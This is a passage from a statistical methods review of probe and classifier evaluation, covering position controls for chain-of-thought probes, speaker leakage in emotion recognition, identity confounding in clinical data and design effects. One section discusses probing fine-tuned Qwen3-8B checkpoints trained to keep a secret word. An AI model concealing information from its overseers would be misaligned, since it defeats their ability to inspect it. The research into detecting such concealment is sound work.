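Each combination of model and task has its own linear probe, which makes 50 probes at the layers used for the main results. All the states from one question go into the same cross-validation fold, so no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on. This group-disjoint split, with the question as the group, doesn't control for position. An earlier study, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), found that states from earlier positions recover the answer more often than states from later ones. New questions have early and late positions too,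 so a probe could score well by detecting where in the chain a state comes from.

### How well position alone can do

The scores in this study are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering state higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading because always predicting "failed" would be right for about 83% of LLaMA's states.

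Suppose there are only two positions, early and late, which are equally common, and states recover the answer 80% of the time at the early position and 20% of the time at the late one. A probe that detects only position gives every early state the same high score and every late state the same low score. Early states make up 80% of the states that recover the answer, and late states make up 80% of those that fail.

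| Recovering state | Failed state | Share of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Late | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Correct |
| Early | Early | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | Tie |
| Late | Late | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | Tie |
| Late | Early | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Wrong |

The AUROC is 0.64 plus half of 0.32, or 0.80. A probe that can't distinguish any two states at the same position therefore scores about as high as the average in the study.

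### Two kinds of control label

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task in two ways. The table shows both versions for four questions and two positions, where 1 means recovering and 0 means failed.

| Labels | Early position, questions 1 to 4 | Late position, questions 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Origin control | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Within-position control | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

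The origin control gives all states at a position the same random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same. Position replaces the word type used in the original control task. The labels are unrelated to solving the question, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the position. Positive selectivity shows that the real labels are easier to predict than arbitrary labels attached to positions.

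The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, separately in each fold. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions are labeled as successes there becomes random. In the 80% and 20% example, a probe that only detects position would also score about 0.80 on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be about zero. Positive selectivity shows that the probe uses something that differs between states at the same position.

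The second control matches the confound better. Random labels change arbitrarily from one position to the next, whereas real success rates may change gradually along the chain. A linear probe could easily learn to distinguish early positions from late ones and still fail to learn a separate label for position 17.

The next table gives averages over the 25 tasks, along with four individual results. Each single-task control score is the real score minus selectivity.

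| Model and task | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Within-position selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, average | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen, average | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.263 |
| LLaMA, multistep arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.180 |
| LLaMA, Boolean expressions | 0.709 | 0.609 | 0.508 | 0.201 |
| Qwen, tracking three shuffled objects | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.532 | 0.270 |
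| Qwen, causal judgement | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 | 0.042 |

On average, the position rates account for little of the real score. Within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 probes, although Qwen's probe for causal judgement shouldn't count. It scores 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 between folds, so it may be no better than guessing. Nearly half of its small selectivity comes from the control scoring below 0.5.

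Position matters much more in some tasks than in others. LLaMA's raw score is far higher for multistep arithmetic than for Boolean expressions, but its selectivity is slightly lower, because the position rates alone score 0.699 in arithmetic. The lower selectivity doesn't show that the arithmetic probe is worse at comparing states at the same position, since a probe can add less when position already ranks many pairs correctly. In the two-position example, a probe that keeps the early states above the late ones and ranks 80% of same-position pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.896, but a selectivity of only 0.096. If both positions had the same success rate, a probe that ranked 80% of all pairs correctly would have a selectivity of 0.30.

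Scoring the probe separately at each position would avoid this problem. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) comes close by scoring its probes within five intervals of the chain. The probes predict which operation a stretch of reasoning performs, such as extracting facts or stating the final answer. The paper also trains a classifier on position alone, divided into 50 intervals. Position was informative, especially for operations that tend to come at a fixed stage, but the hidden-state probe did better for every operation in all three models tested.

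Such a baseline needs no random labels, and it works for other simple cues too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on the last state of a prompt to predict whether the program a model is about to write will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses probes to find the step at which a chain goes wrong, and compares them with a rule that always picks the step at the same fraction of the chain's length. The within-position control instead measures how much of the position pattern a probe of the same kind can learn from the states.

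### Other cues at the same position

The within-position control rules out only position as an explanation for a probe's score. Suppose half of a task's questions are easy, with 80% of the states recovering the answer at every position, and the other half are hard, with 20% doing so. A probe that recognises only whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.80, by the same calculation as before. Shuffling within positions mixes easy and hard questions, so the control falls to 0.5 and selectivity is 0.30, slightly above LLaMA's average. Holding out whole questions doesn't help, because the held-out questions are also a mix of easy and hard.

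Mehrafarin and Konstas report that probe scores do not correlate significantly with the models' accuracy on a task, but they compare whole tasks rather than questions within a task. Shuffling the labels within each chain would control for each question's success rate, because it leaves that rate unchanged.

Their interventions show that states from the same chain can have very different effects on the answer. For each question, they averaged the recovering states and the failed states separately, then rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point along one of the two averages. LLaMA's accuracy was 80% with the recovering average and 9% with the failed one, compared with 46% without rotation. A large gap is expected because the states were labeled by their effect on the answer, and it doesn't show whether the probe detects the same difference.

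The next token is another possible cue. All the states come from layers near the top of the network, where a transplanted state strongly influences the first token the model writes. A state from just before the answer might make the model begin with an answer, and one from the middle of a sentence might make it continue with prose. If no answer can be read from the result, the label is "failed". The probe might therefore partly detect whether the model is about to write something that looks like an answer.

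The results for probes tested on other tasks are compatible with this. In LLaMA, probes trained on the three arithmetic tasks transferred better to one another than to other types of task. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that multistep computation sets arithmetic apart, but the arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numbers as answers. Shuffling labels among states that precede the same token would help to separate these two explanations. Position probably does not explain the transfer in general, because the average AUROC across all pairs of tasks was 0.663 for LLaMA's real probes and 0.518 for its within-position controls.

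### Moving whole sequences of labels

Jiang used another kind of shuffle with small networks trained to track a running quantity through a sequence of symbols. In one task, the quantity is the count of brackets still open. Position partly predicts this count, because the first bracket is always an opening one and the count is odd after an odd number of brackets.

Jiang's control gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. With two pairs of brackets, for example, the only possible sequences are (()) and ()(), with labels 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0. Swapping them changes only the second label, and a rule that uses only position can still get 87.5% of the labels right if both sequences are equally common.

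The table gives accuracies in percent for ten permutations across three training runs of the models. The third task is to track the order of three objects as they are rearranged.

| Quantity tracked | Uniform guessing | Position alone | Shuffled series | Highest real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of ones so far is odd | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8–50.2 | 99.97–100 |
| Number of open brackets | 9.1 | 24.2 | 24.2–24.3 | 100 |
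| Order of three objects | 16.7 | 17.7 | 17.5–17.9 | 93.8 in the transformer, near 100 in the others |

The control probes match the position-only rate at every layer. For the brackets, position fully explains the control score of 24%, so the excess over the 9% expected from uniform guessing is not a sign of memorisation. Shuffling all the labels together, regardless of position, would have removed the relationship between label and position. The control score would then have excluded what a probe can gain from position, and that gain would have been wrongly attributed to the network.

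Moving a whole series also preserves the links between neighbouring labels, such as the number of open brackets changing by one at each step. The within-position control breaks these links because it shuffles each position separately. But whole series are easy to exchange only between sequences of equal length, and chains of thought vary in length.

Jiang's bracket sequences also contained shortcuts other than position. The task in a second test was to identify which of two bracket types was the innermost one still open, at positions chosen to make this hard to guess. Position alone gave 49.9%, but a classifier that used only the counts of the symbols so far reached 75.5%. Jiang therefore matched the test cases on those counts and on the last four symbols, which lowered the scores from both shortcuts to exactly 50%. On these matched cases, a probe on the third of four layers scored 96.1%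 in a transformer trained to predict the bracket type and 54.3% in one trained only to count open brackets.

### Recognising the checkpoint

The cue can also be the model itself, when a probe learns from several fine-tuned versions of one network. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, as in the game Taboo. They made 20 versions, or checkpoints, four for each of five words. For each word, they trained two checkpoints to give hints and two to refuse, and mixed ordinary conversations into the training data of one checkpoint in each pair.

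Linear probes then predicted the secret word, or its absence in the original model, from the average state over a reply. Accuracy was above 98% in every condition, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and was at least 98.3% even when the prompts were unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?".

However, the cross-validation put records from the same checkpoint in both the training and test data. Each checkpoint supplied about 100 records per condition, so with five folds, about 80 were in the training data whenever the other 20 were tested. Fine-tuning can leave many traces in a model's states that are unrelated to the word, and a probe could use these to identify each of the 20 checkpoints and learn which word belongs to it. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and say the result doesn't establish that the probes would decode the word from a new checkpoint.

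Grouping doesn't always make such a difference. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also probes chains of thought, ignoring the grouping by question changed the results by at most 2 percentage points. The dataset had only about three continuations per question, so recognising the question could help a probe only a little. Recognising the checkpoint can help much more when there are 20 checkpoints with about 100 records each.

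A second test by Bersia and Gaintseva is stronger evidence that the probes detect the word itself. They trained probes on one of 16 combinations of fine-tuning method, data mixture and prompt type, and tested them on the other 15, 12 of which involve different checkpoints. They report strong transfer. The new checkpoints aren't completely independent, since those for the same word share training conversations. They also left out the unrelated questions, where a lasting trace of the checkpoint is the most plausible alternative explanation. Another method, which decodes words from the states using the model's own output weights, was close to its shuffled-label baseline for some of those prompts.

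A control task could measure how much the original probes gained from recognising checkpoints. It would label all of a checkpoint's records with one randomly chosen word. If the probes still scored close to 98%, the original accuracy would be no evidence that they had found the secret words. Shuffling the labels record by record would make the original result look more reliable than it is, because any probe would score at about the guessing rate on such labels. Random labels work as a control only if they keep the structure that a probe could exploit, such as the success rate at each position, one label per checkpoint or, in recordings of people, one label per person.

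## Speech emotion recognition: when the same speakers are in training and test

Peng and Nuchged scored their emotion probes on speakers the probes had never heard. Many studies of speech emotion recognition split the clips at random instead, which puts every actor's voice in both the training and the test data. Prince Baah-Mensah and Dennis Asamoah Owusu measured how much this inflates accuracy by running seven published set-ups with both kinds of split. (Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), shares only its main title with the study of multilingual models mentioned earlier.)

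Six of the set-ups are networks trained from scratch to recognise emotions. The seventh is close to a probe, because it trains only a small classifier on a weighted average of the layers of a frozen speech model, wav2vec 2.0.

### Seven set-ups with two kinds of split

The recordings come from four collections of emotional speech. RAVDESS has 24 speakers and eight emotions, while EMO-DB (10 speakers), SAVEE (4) and EARS (107) have seven emotions each. In the shared condition, a random split puts clips from the same speakers in the training, validation and test data. In the disjoint condition, the test speakers appear nowhere else, and the averages for normalising the input come from the training speakers only. Each test uses four speakers for RAVDESS and one for EMO-DB or SAVEE.

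The table gives the accuracy in percent, first with the same speakers in training and test, then with different speakers. The number in brackets is the difference in percentage points, which the paper calls the speaker-memorisation gap.

| Set-up | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0, small classifier | 84.7 → 70.8 (14.0) | 96.8 → 89.9 (6.9) | 84.4 → 58.8 (25.7) |
| EmoFormer (convolutions and transformer) | 91.5 → 55.2 (36.3) | 93.4 → 64.2 (29.2) | 89.1 → 29.6 (59.5) |
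| Convolutional network A | 84.7 → 36.9 (47.8) | 92.5 → 54.9 (37.6) | 88.1 → 25.0 (63.1) |
| Network B (A with an LSTM) | 83.1 → 41.0 (42.1) | 91.7 → 55.4 (36.3) | 84.4 → 24.8 (59.6) |
| Network C (A with a GRU) | 82.2 → 38.2 (44.0) | 92.3 → 53.0 (39.3) | 83.3 → 28.5 (54.8) |
| Recurrent network with attention | 74.2 → 52.1 (22.0) | 79.0 → 60.0 (19.1) | 64.4 → 33.0 (31.4) |
| Vision transformer on spectrograms | 52.4 → 38.5 (13.9) | 61.7 → 53.4 (8.3) | 54.9 → 33.1 (21.7) |

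On EARS, the researchers tested only EmoFormer, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% with shared speakers to 49.6% with new ones. Only the shared-speaker result is close to the published 83%. On EMO-DB, the reruns of networks A to C also came close to the published average of 91.9% only with shared speakers, averaging 92.2% with shared speakers and 54.4% with new ones. On RAVDESS and SAVEE, the reruns of these networks fell about 11 and 6 points short of the published averages even with shared speakers, probably because the original paper left out some of its settings.

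A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. The vision transformer has small gaps partly because it does poorly with familiar speakers too. The paper therefore also divides the disjoint accuracy by the shared accuracy, but this ratio flatters a model that has failed completely. For network A on SAVEE it is 28%, even though a quarter of SAVEE's clips are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would also score 25.0%. (The paper gives 14.3% as the chance level, which would be the majority-class rate only if all seven emotions were equally common.)

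### What else the gap contains

*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. This conclusion is too strong, because the two conditions differ in more than their speakers.

Several of the original studies added altered copies of each clip, shifted in pitch, stretched in time or overlaid with noise, before splitting the data, so the test set contained near-duplicates of training clips. The shared condition reproduces this practice, whereas in the disjoint condition only the training clips have altered copies. (This follows the paper's discussion; its methods section describes augmentation as identical in both conditions.) The gaps range from 29 to 63 points for EmoFormer and networks A to C, which use altered copies, and from 7 to 31 points for the other three set-ups, which don't. The architectures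 differ too, so the copies may not explain the whole difference. Rerunning the shared condition while keeping each clip and its copies on the same side of the split would show how much the near-duplicates matter.

Altered copies probably account for much of the EARS result. EARS has 749 clips from 107 speakers, exactly seven per speaker, which suggests one for each emotion. If so, when a speaker's angry clip is in the test data, a random split can only put altered copies or other pieces of that same clip in the training data as further angry examples from that speaker. The paper presents the 31-point gap on EARS as evidence that the problem isn't confined to small collections, but memorising speakers may contribute little to that gap.

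On SAVEE, the disjoint condition also leaves only two of the four speakers for training, because one is in the test set and another is in the validation set. (The paper's text gives three training speakers.) Every set-up has its largest gap on SAVEE, and part of that gap must come from training on so few speakers.

The gap also depends on how hard the emotions are to tell apart. When Baah-Mensah and Owusu kept only four emotions from EMO-DB, the gap shrank from 19.1 to 6.9 points for the recurrent network and from 8.3 to 3.0 for the vision transformer.

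They tentatively suggest that the gaps are relatively small for the frozen wav2vec 2.0 set-up because its representations are largely independent of the speaker. This seems unlikely, since Naowarat and colleagues could usually identify the speaker from the states of HuBERT, a similar model. The gaps may instead be small because the set-up has no altered copies to memorise and far fewer weights to train than a whole network.

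### A diagnosis, an emotion or the speaker's identity

In RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, every actor performs every emotion, so recognising the actor reveals almost nothing about a clip's emotion. Shared speakers can still inflate the score, but in a different way from when the label is a diagnosis.

| Relation between label and speaker | Example | What a familiar voice gives away | Effect of a disjoint split |
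|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each speaker | Diagnosis, dialect | The label itself | Removes this shortcut |
| Varies within each speaker | Emotion, phone | How this person sounds under each label | Tests whether the cues carry over to new people |
| Is the speaker | Speaker identity | The answer the probe is supposed to give | Makes the task impossible |

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example in which each person's label is constant. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person supplies ten records and the split is random, the classifier can recognise each person by their speed. It learns that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and it gets every test record right. When tested on people it has never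 seen, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50%.

Results from *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Laishram, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) show how large this effect could be in a speech model. The study probed Gemma-4-12B on TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud. When no speaker appeared in both training and test data, the best probe for the speakers' eight dialect regions had a macro-F1 score of only 0.25 (this score averages performance over the classes, and 1 is perfect). Another probe identified speakers from its training data with 99.7% accuracy. On a random split, a classifier could therefore get the region right at least 99.7% of the time by recognising the speaker and looking up their region, without having learned anything about dialects.

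Suppose the label varies within each speaker. One speaker has a pitch of 110 hertz when calm and 130 when angry, and another has 170 and 190. The speaker's identity alone predicts anger no better than chance, and a single pitch threshold for both speakers gets at most 75% right. A classifier that recognises the speaker and uses a threshold of 120 for the first and 180 for the second is always right. It does recognise emotion, but only in these two speakers, because it has learned how each of them sounds when angry. If a new speaker's pitch is 140 when calm and 160 when angry, either threshold gives both clips the same label.

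Measuring pitch relative to each speaker's average would solve the problem in this example, since anger is 10 hertz above the average for all three speakers. The study behind the wav2vec 2.0 set-up reported 75.7% accuracy on RAVDESS with disjoint speakers, and 84.3% when it also used a similar method, normalising each speaker's features, including those of the test speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the higher figure to leakage and note that their shared condition reproduces it, at 84.7%. The match looks like a coincidence. Normalising a test speaker's features requires several of that person's recordings but none of their emotion labels, whereas the shared condition trains on labelled clips from the same person. Whether normalisation is fair depends on whether the finished system would have several recordings of a new user.

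Saeb and colleagues also tested a label that varies within each person. They classified activities, such as walking or sitting, from a phone's motion sensors. With a random split, the error rate was about 2% regardless of the amount of data. When the training and test sets had no people in common, it was 27% with one person in the training set and about 7% with 29. The gap between the two splits therefore depends heavily on how many people are in the training set, as the SAVEE results also suggest.

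When the label is the speaker, the training and test data have to share speakers, because a probe can't identify someone who wasn't in its training data. This is why Laishram and colleagues used disjoint speakers for every task except speaker identification, and they describe the 99.7% as accuracy among known speakers. If a speaker's training and test clips come from one session, the probe may rely on cues from the room or the microphone, so the test clips should come from another day and preferably another device. To find out whether a model's states distinguish voices in general, one can use them to judge whether two clips from unfamiliar speakers come from the same person, or choose a subspace on some speakers and train the probe on others, as Naowarat and colleagues did with HuBERT.

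### Shuffling diagnoses between people

A disjoint split prevents identity confounding but doesn't show how much it affected an earlier result. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test that keeps the random split and changes the labels.

1. Split the records at random, so that most people have records in both the training and the test data.
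2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, and give all of a person's records that person's new diagnosis.
3. Train the classifier on the new labels and score it on the new labels of the test records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The shuffled diagnoses have nothing to do with anyone's health, so a classifier can do reliably better than chance only by recognising people. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with people in place of word types. The median score over the shuffles is the control score. It measures how well the classifier can score from identity alone. The share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels is a p-value for whether the classifier detects the disease.

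Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to phone data from 22 men, each with at least 100 records. Eleven had Parkinson's disease and 11 were healthy men of the same ages. A classifier using 13 voice measurements had an AUROC of 0.952, and the median AUROC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954. The selectivity is therefore about zero, and the score is no evidence that the classifier detected Parkinson's disease. When the data were split by person, the classifier again did no better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.72).

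A second classifier used measurements of how the men tapped on the screen. Identity confounding was again strong, but only 1.4% of the shuffles matched the real score, so this classifier did detect something related to the disease. Splitting the data by person also gave some evidence of this, with a p-value of 0.055.

A high score on shuffled diagnoses doesn't rule out a real effect. In one of the paper's simulations, where people differed individually and the disease also had a clear effect, the AUROC was 0.97 with a random split and 0.95 with a split by person. The disease can also raise the shuffled score a little by making people easier to tell apart. In a simulation where the only difference was between patients and healthy people, the median score for shuffled diagnoses was 0.55.

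The test also needs enough people. With two patients and two healthy people, there are only six ways to assign the diagnoses, including the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

The shuffle would have to work differently for emotions, because each person has several labels. One could randomly remap the emotion labels separately for each speaker, so that one speaker's angry clips all count as "sad" and another's all count as "happy". A classifier could still learn these labels by memorising how each person sounds in each emotion, but cues shared by all speakers would be useless. *Beyond Accuracy* didn't include such a control, which would have measured memorisation directly without reducing the number of training speakers. For speaker identity, shuffling by person only renames the speakers and leaves the accuracy unchanged, so it can't serve as a control.

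### Do disjoint splits underestimate accuracy?

Saeb and colleagues argue that the split between training and test data should match how the tool will be used. A diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so its test data should come from people outside the training data. A tool that predicts how a known patient's condition will develop should be trained on that patient's earlier records and tested on later ones. A tool that has to work in new hospitals should be tested on hospitals left entirely out of the training data.

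They supported this with simulated patients, comparing the error estimated from each split with the error on ten further simulated people. Splitting by person gave the closer estimate. Splitting at random gave errors that were far too low, especially when there were few people. They also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that almost half had split the records at random.

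Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, disagreed in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Cross-validation assumes that the training and test data have the same distribution. If each person's readings cluster around their own value, and all records are treated as independent draws from the mixture of these clusters, then two random halves of the records meet this assumption. But leaving out one person removes a whole cluster from the training data and makes it the entire test set. The training data may then lack part of the pattern the classifier needs, so it underfits and makes more errors. In a real dataset, Little found that, for every person left out, the distribution of one measurement differed significantly between that person's data and the training data.

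On this view, underfitting in the disjoint split could explain a large gap between the splits, even without identity confounding in the random one. Little adds that splitting by person does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age and still do well on new people. He advises trying both splits, treating an unexpected difference as a sign of possible confounding, and removing its cause.

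Little's mixture describes future records from the same people, but a classifier meant to diagnose strangers isn't ready for use until it can cope with the differences between people. Little's point about underfitting still matters when data are scarce. A tool trained on all four SAVEE speakers, for example, might do better on a fifth than the tests with two training speakers suggest.

Underfitting in a split by person can't explain the median of 0.954 for shuffled diagnoses in the voice data, because that figure comes entirely from random splits. Identity confounding must have been present. But the tapping data partly support Little. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues increased the number of people from 22 to 48 and then 290, models tested with a split by person became much better at detecting the disease, so they had been underfitting with fewer people. Even 240 people were too few for the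 voice data, where none of 30 different splits by person gave a p-value below 0.05.

Some researchers now report results from both splits and treat them as bounds. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* (2021), a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, calls this the best practice, on the understanding that the random split overestimates performance and the split by animal underestimates it. The bounds are useful only if they are close together, and for network A on SAVEE they would be too far apart, at 88% and 25%.

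### Group identifiers that do not identify people

A disjoint split separates speakers only if its group identifiers correspond to speakers. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, Wu (2026) examined public collections of infant sounds, mostly cries labelled with what the infant supposedly needed, and split them so that no group appeared in both training and test data. On inspection, the groups did not correspond to individual infants in any of the three main collections. In one, the identifier stood for the device or account that had uploaded the clip. In another, each of the 207 clips had its own identifier, so the grouped split was a random one. In the third, clips shared a group only if their names marked them as versions of the same file.

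Wu then searched for related clips on opposite sides of the split. In the third collection, 13 pairs had identical waveforms, but their files differed, so a check for identical files would miss them. The second collection had five pairs of overlapping slices from one long recording. Eight pairs in the first collection also looked suspicious, but the evidence was weaker.

Removing all 65 suspected duplicates from the test clips changed the macro-F1 scores within each collection by between −0.072 and +0.015, so they had not systematically inflated the results. Identity confounding could still be large, because the search could find copies of the same sound but would usually have missed two different cries by the same infant. Without identifiers for the infants, nobody can split these collections or shuffle their labels by infant.

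### Recording conditions that follow the label

Even when the speaker identifiers are correct, a model may be able to predict the label from the recording conditions. In COVID-19 speech data, for example, people who have just tested positive record themselves in different places from everyone else.

*COVYT* (Triantafyllopoulos, Semertzidou and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 185 online videos of 65 speakers, mostly celebrities, each recorded both with and without COVID-19. The researchers cut the videos into 10,413 utterances and trained classifiers to detect the infection. Scores average the accuracy on infected and uninfected speech, so guessing gives 50%. With features from wav2vec 2.0, the score for single utterances was 97.5% when each speaker's utterances were split at random between training and test, and 71.2% when no speaker was in both.

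A third split kept the same speakers in training and test but put all utterances from each video on one side. The score was 71.9%, almost the same as with disjoint speakers. The researchers conclude that much of the inflation may come from splitting single recordings, whose utterances share a room and a microphone, rather than from the voices. The comparison supports this, but most speakers have only one video per condition, so the researchers tested each speaker in the condition missing from that speaker's training data. A classifier that had memorised a label for each voice would have been wrong every time. The score therefore shows that such memorisation didn't dominate in this split, but it doesn't show how much a familiar voice could have helped in the random split.

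Even with disjoint speakers, a classifier can use the recording setting as a shortcut. Of the 89 videos with infected speakers, 56 were self-recorded, usually on a phone. Of the 96 others, which were mostly interviews and speeches, 12 were self-recorded. A rule that labels the speaker in every self-recorded video as infected, and all other speakers as uninfected, would be right for 63% of the videos with infected speakers and 88% of the rest, for an average of 75%. The best classifier scored 74.2% on whole videos with disjoint speakers. We don't know whether it relied on the recording setting, but it could have reached that score without detecting anything about the disease.

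In *SpeechDx*, a benchmark for detecting health conditions from speech, Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026) found a more basic fault in a larger collection, COVID-19 Sounds. Its official split had some of the same speakers in training and test data, so they replaced it with one with no shared speakers. Linear probes on twelve audio models then reached an AUROC of at most 0.70 for COVID-19 in that collection and 0.79 in another. They didn't report scores for the official split, so the effect of the overlap is unknown. They also warn that volunteers made these recordings on many devices and in many places, which a split by speaker doesn't correct.

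Testing for such a shortcut requires breaking the link between the label and the recording conditions. Gaël Varoquaux, in his part of the reply to Saeb and colleagues, describes a study that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so the researchers tested their predictions on scans chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. The equivalent for COVYT would be to score only self-recorded videos from new speakers, but with 12 uninfected examples the result would be very uncertain.

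## Depression from wrist movement: many recordings from few people

Splitting the data by person stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising people. The researcher must still decide whether its score on new people is better than chance, which is hard when thousands of recordings come from a few dozen people. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) examines what can still go wrong when the split is correct. The preprint's classifiers detect depression from wrist movement or smartphone data. They aren't probes, because their inputs are measurements of behaviour rather than hidden states, but a probe trained on recordings from few speakers faces the same statistical problems.

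### Four tests on data with no effect

Alve simulated participants with 8 to 30 windows each. A window is a stretch of recording that the classifier scores separately, and it has 12 measurements. The standard deviation is 1.0 between participants and only 0.6 between windows from the same participant. Alve used the same logistic classifier and the same cross-validation on every simulated dataset, keeping each participant's windows in a single fold, and then applied four tests for an effect at a nominal error rate of 5%.

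- The window test treats every window as an independent observation and compares the AUROC with 0.5.
- The window bootstrap resamples single windows and reports an effect if the 95% interval for the AUROC excludes 0.5.
- The participant bootstrap first averages each participant's window scores into one score, then resamples participants.
- The permutation test shuffles the labels among participants, reruns the whole analysis 99 times and compares the real AUROC with the shuffled ones.

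The table shows how often each test reported an effect, in percent. In the last three columns, four of the 12 measurements really differed between the two groups, by 0.6.

| Test | No effect, 20 people | No effect, 40 | No effect, 80 | Real effect, 20 | Real effect, 40 | Real effect, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window test | 70.0 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Window bootstrap | 67.5 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
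| Participant bootstrap | 15.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 37.5 | 51.7 | 95.0 |
| Permutation test | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 51.7 | 92.5 |

With 20 people, the window test gave a positive result almost as often when there was no effect as when there was one. Switching to a bootstrap made no difference because the bootstrap still resampled windows.

Each percentage comes from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets. The permutation test's 10.0% is four false alarms in 40, with a 95% interval from 3% to 24%. Across all three sizes, the percentages correspond to 20 false alarms in 140 datasets for the participant bootstrap and seven in 140, or exactly 5%, for the permutation test. The participant bootstrap therefore does produce too many false alarms, but the simulation can't show how the excess depends on the number of people.

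The comparison also slightly favours the permutation test, which counts only high AUROCs as evidence. The bootstrap tests also report an effect when the whole interval lies below 0.5. Up to half of the false alarms for windows may be below 0.5, and nobody would publish those as a successful classifier. Even if half were excluded, the remaining false success rate of 35 to 40% would be far too high.

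### How much another recording is worth

The design effect explains why windows mislead. Suppose a person supplies m records, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

variance of the average = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of records by it gives the equivalent number of independent records. In the simulation, two windows from the same participant have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. With 19 windows per person, the design effect is about 14, so 760 windows from 40 people are about as informative as 53 independent ones.

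A test that ignores this uses a standard error too small by a factor of √14, or about 3.8. The result is then significant whenever the score is more than 1.96/3.8 = 0.52 true standard errors from chance, which happens about 60% of the time when there is no real effect. The simulated rates are somewhat higher, probably because fitting the classifier adds variation. The design effect doesn't depend on the number of people, so adding people doesn't lower the false alarm rate.

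Even a small correlation between clips from the same person matters when each person supplies many recordings. With five speakers, 1,000 clips each (about what half of VESUS would supply) and an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 5,000 clips are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. Peng and Nuchged compared subspaces on a sample of VESUS that included 1,000 clips in total from the five held-out speakers. At 200 clips per speaker and the same correlation, the design effect is 10.95, and the clips are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Using five times as many clips would add the equivalent of about seven. At this correlation, no number of clips from these speakers could be equivalent to more than 5/0.05 = 100 independent ones.

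For an accuracy of 70%, treating the 1,000 clips as independent gives a 95% interval of ±2.8 percentage points. The design effect widens it to ±9.4 points, and accounting for the fact that the variation is estimated from only five speakers widens it to about ±13. A comparison between two subspaces can be more precise, because a speaker's difficulty cancels out if the speaker is equally hard to classify from both. The relevant correlation is therefore the one between the clips' differences in correctness.

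### Why resampling people is not enough

The participant bootstrap correctly resamples people rather than recordings, but it still gave false alarms in 10 to 17% of the simulated datasets. This is partly because bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) calculated the effect for averages of normally distributed data, using the percentile interval, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled results. The interval misses the true value about 7% of the time with 20 observations and 6% with 40, rather than the intended 5%, so most of the excess false alarms remain unexplained.

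Alve attributes the excess to fitting the classifiers. The bootstrap resamples the participants' finished scores without retraining the classifiers. But the same classifier scores all the participants in a fold, and classifiers for different folds share most of their training data. The permutation test includes these dependencies because it repeats all the steps that produced the score.

1. Run the complete analysis with the real labels and record the AUROC.
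2. Shuffle the labels among the participants, and give all of a participant's windows the same new label.
3. Run the complete analysis again from the beginning, including the division into folds, the scaling, the tuning and any choice between classifiers.
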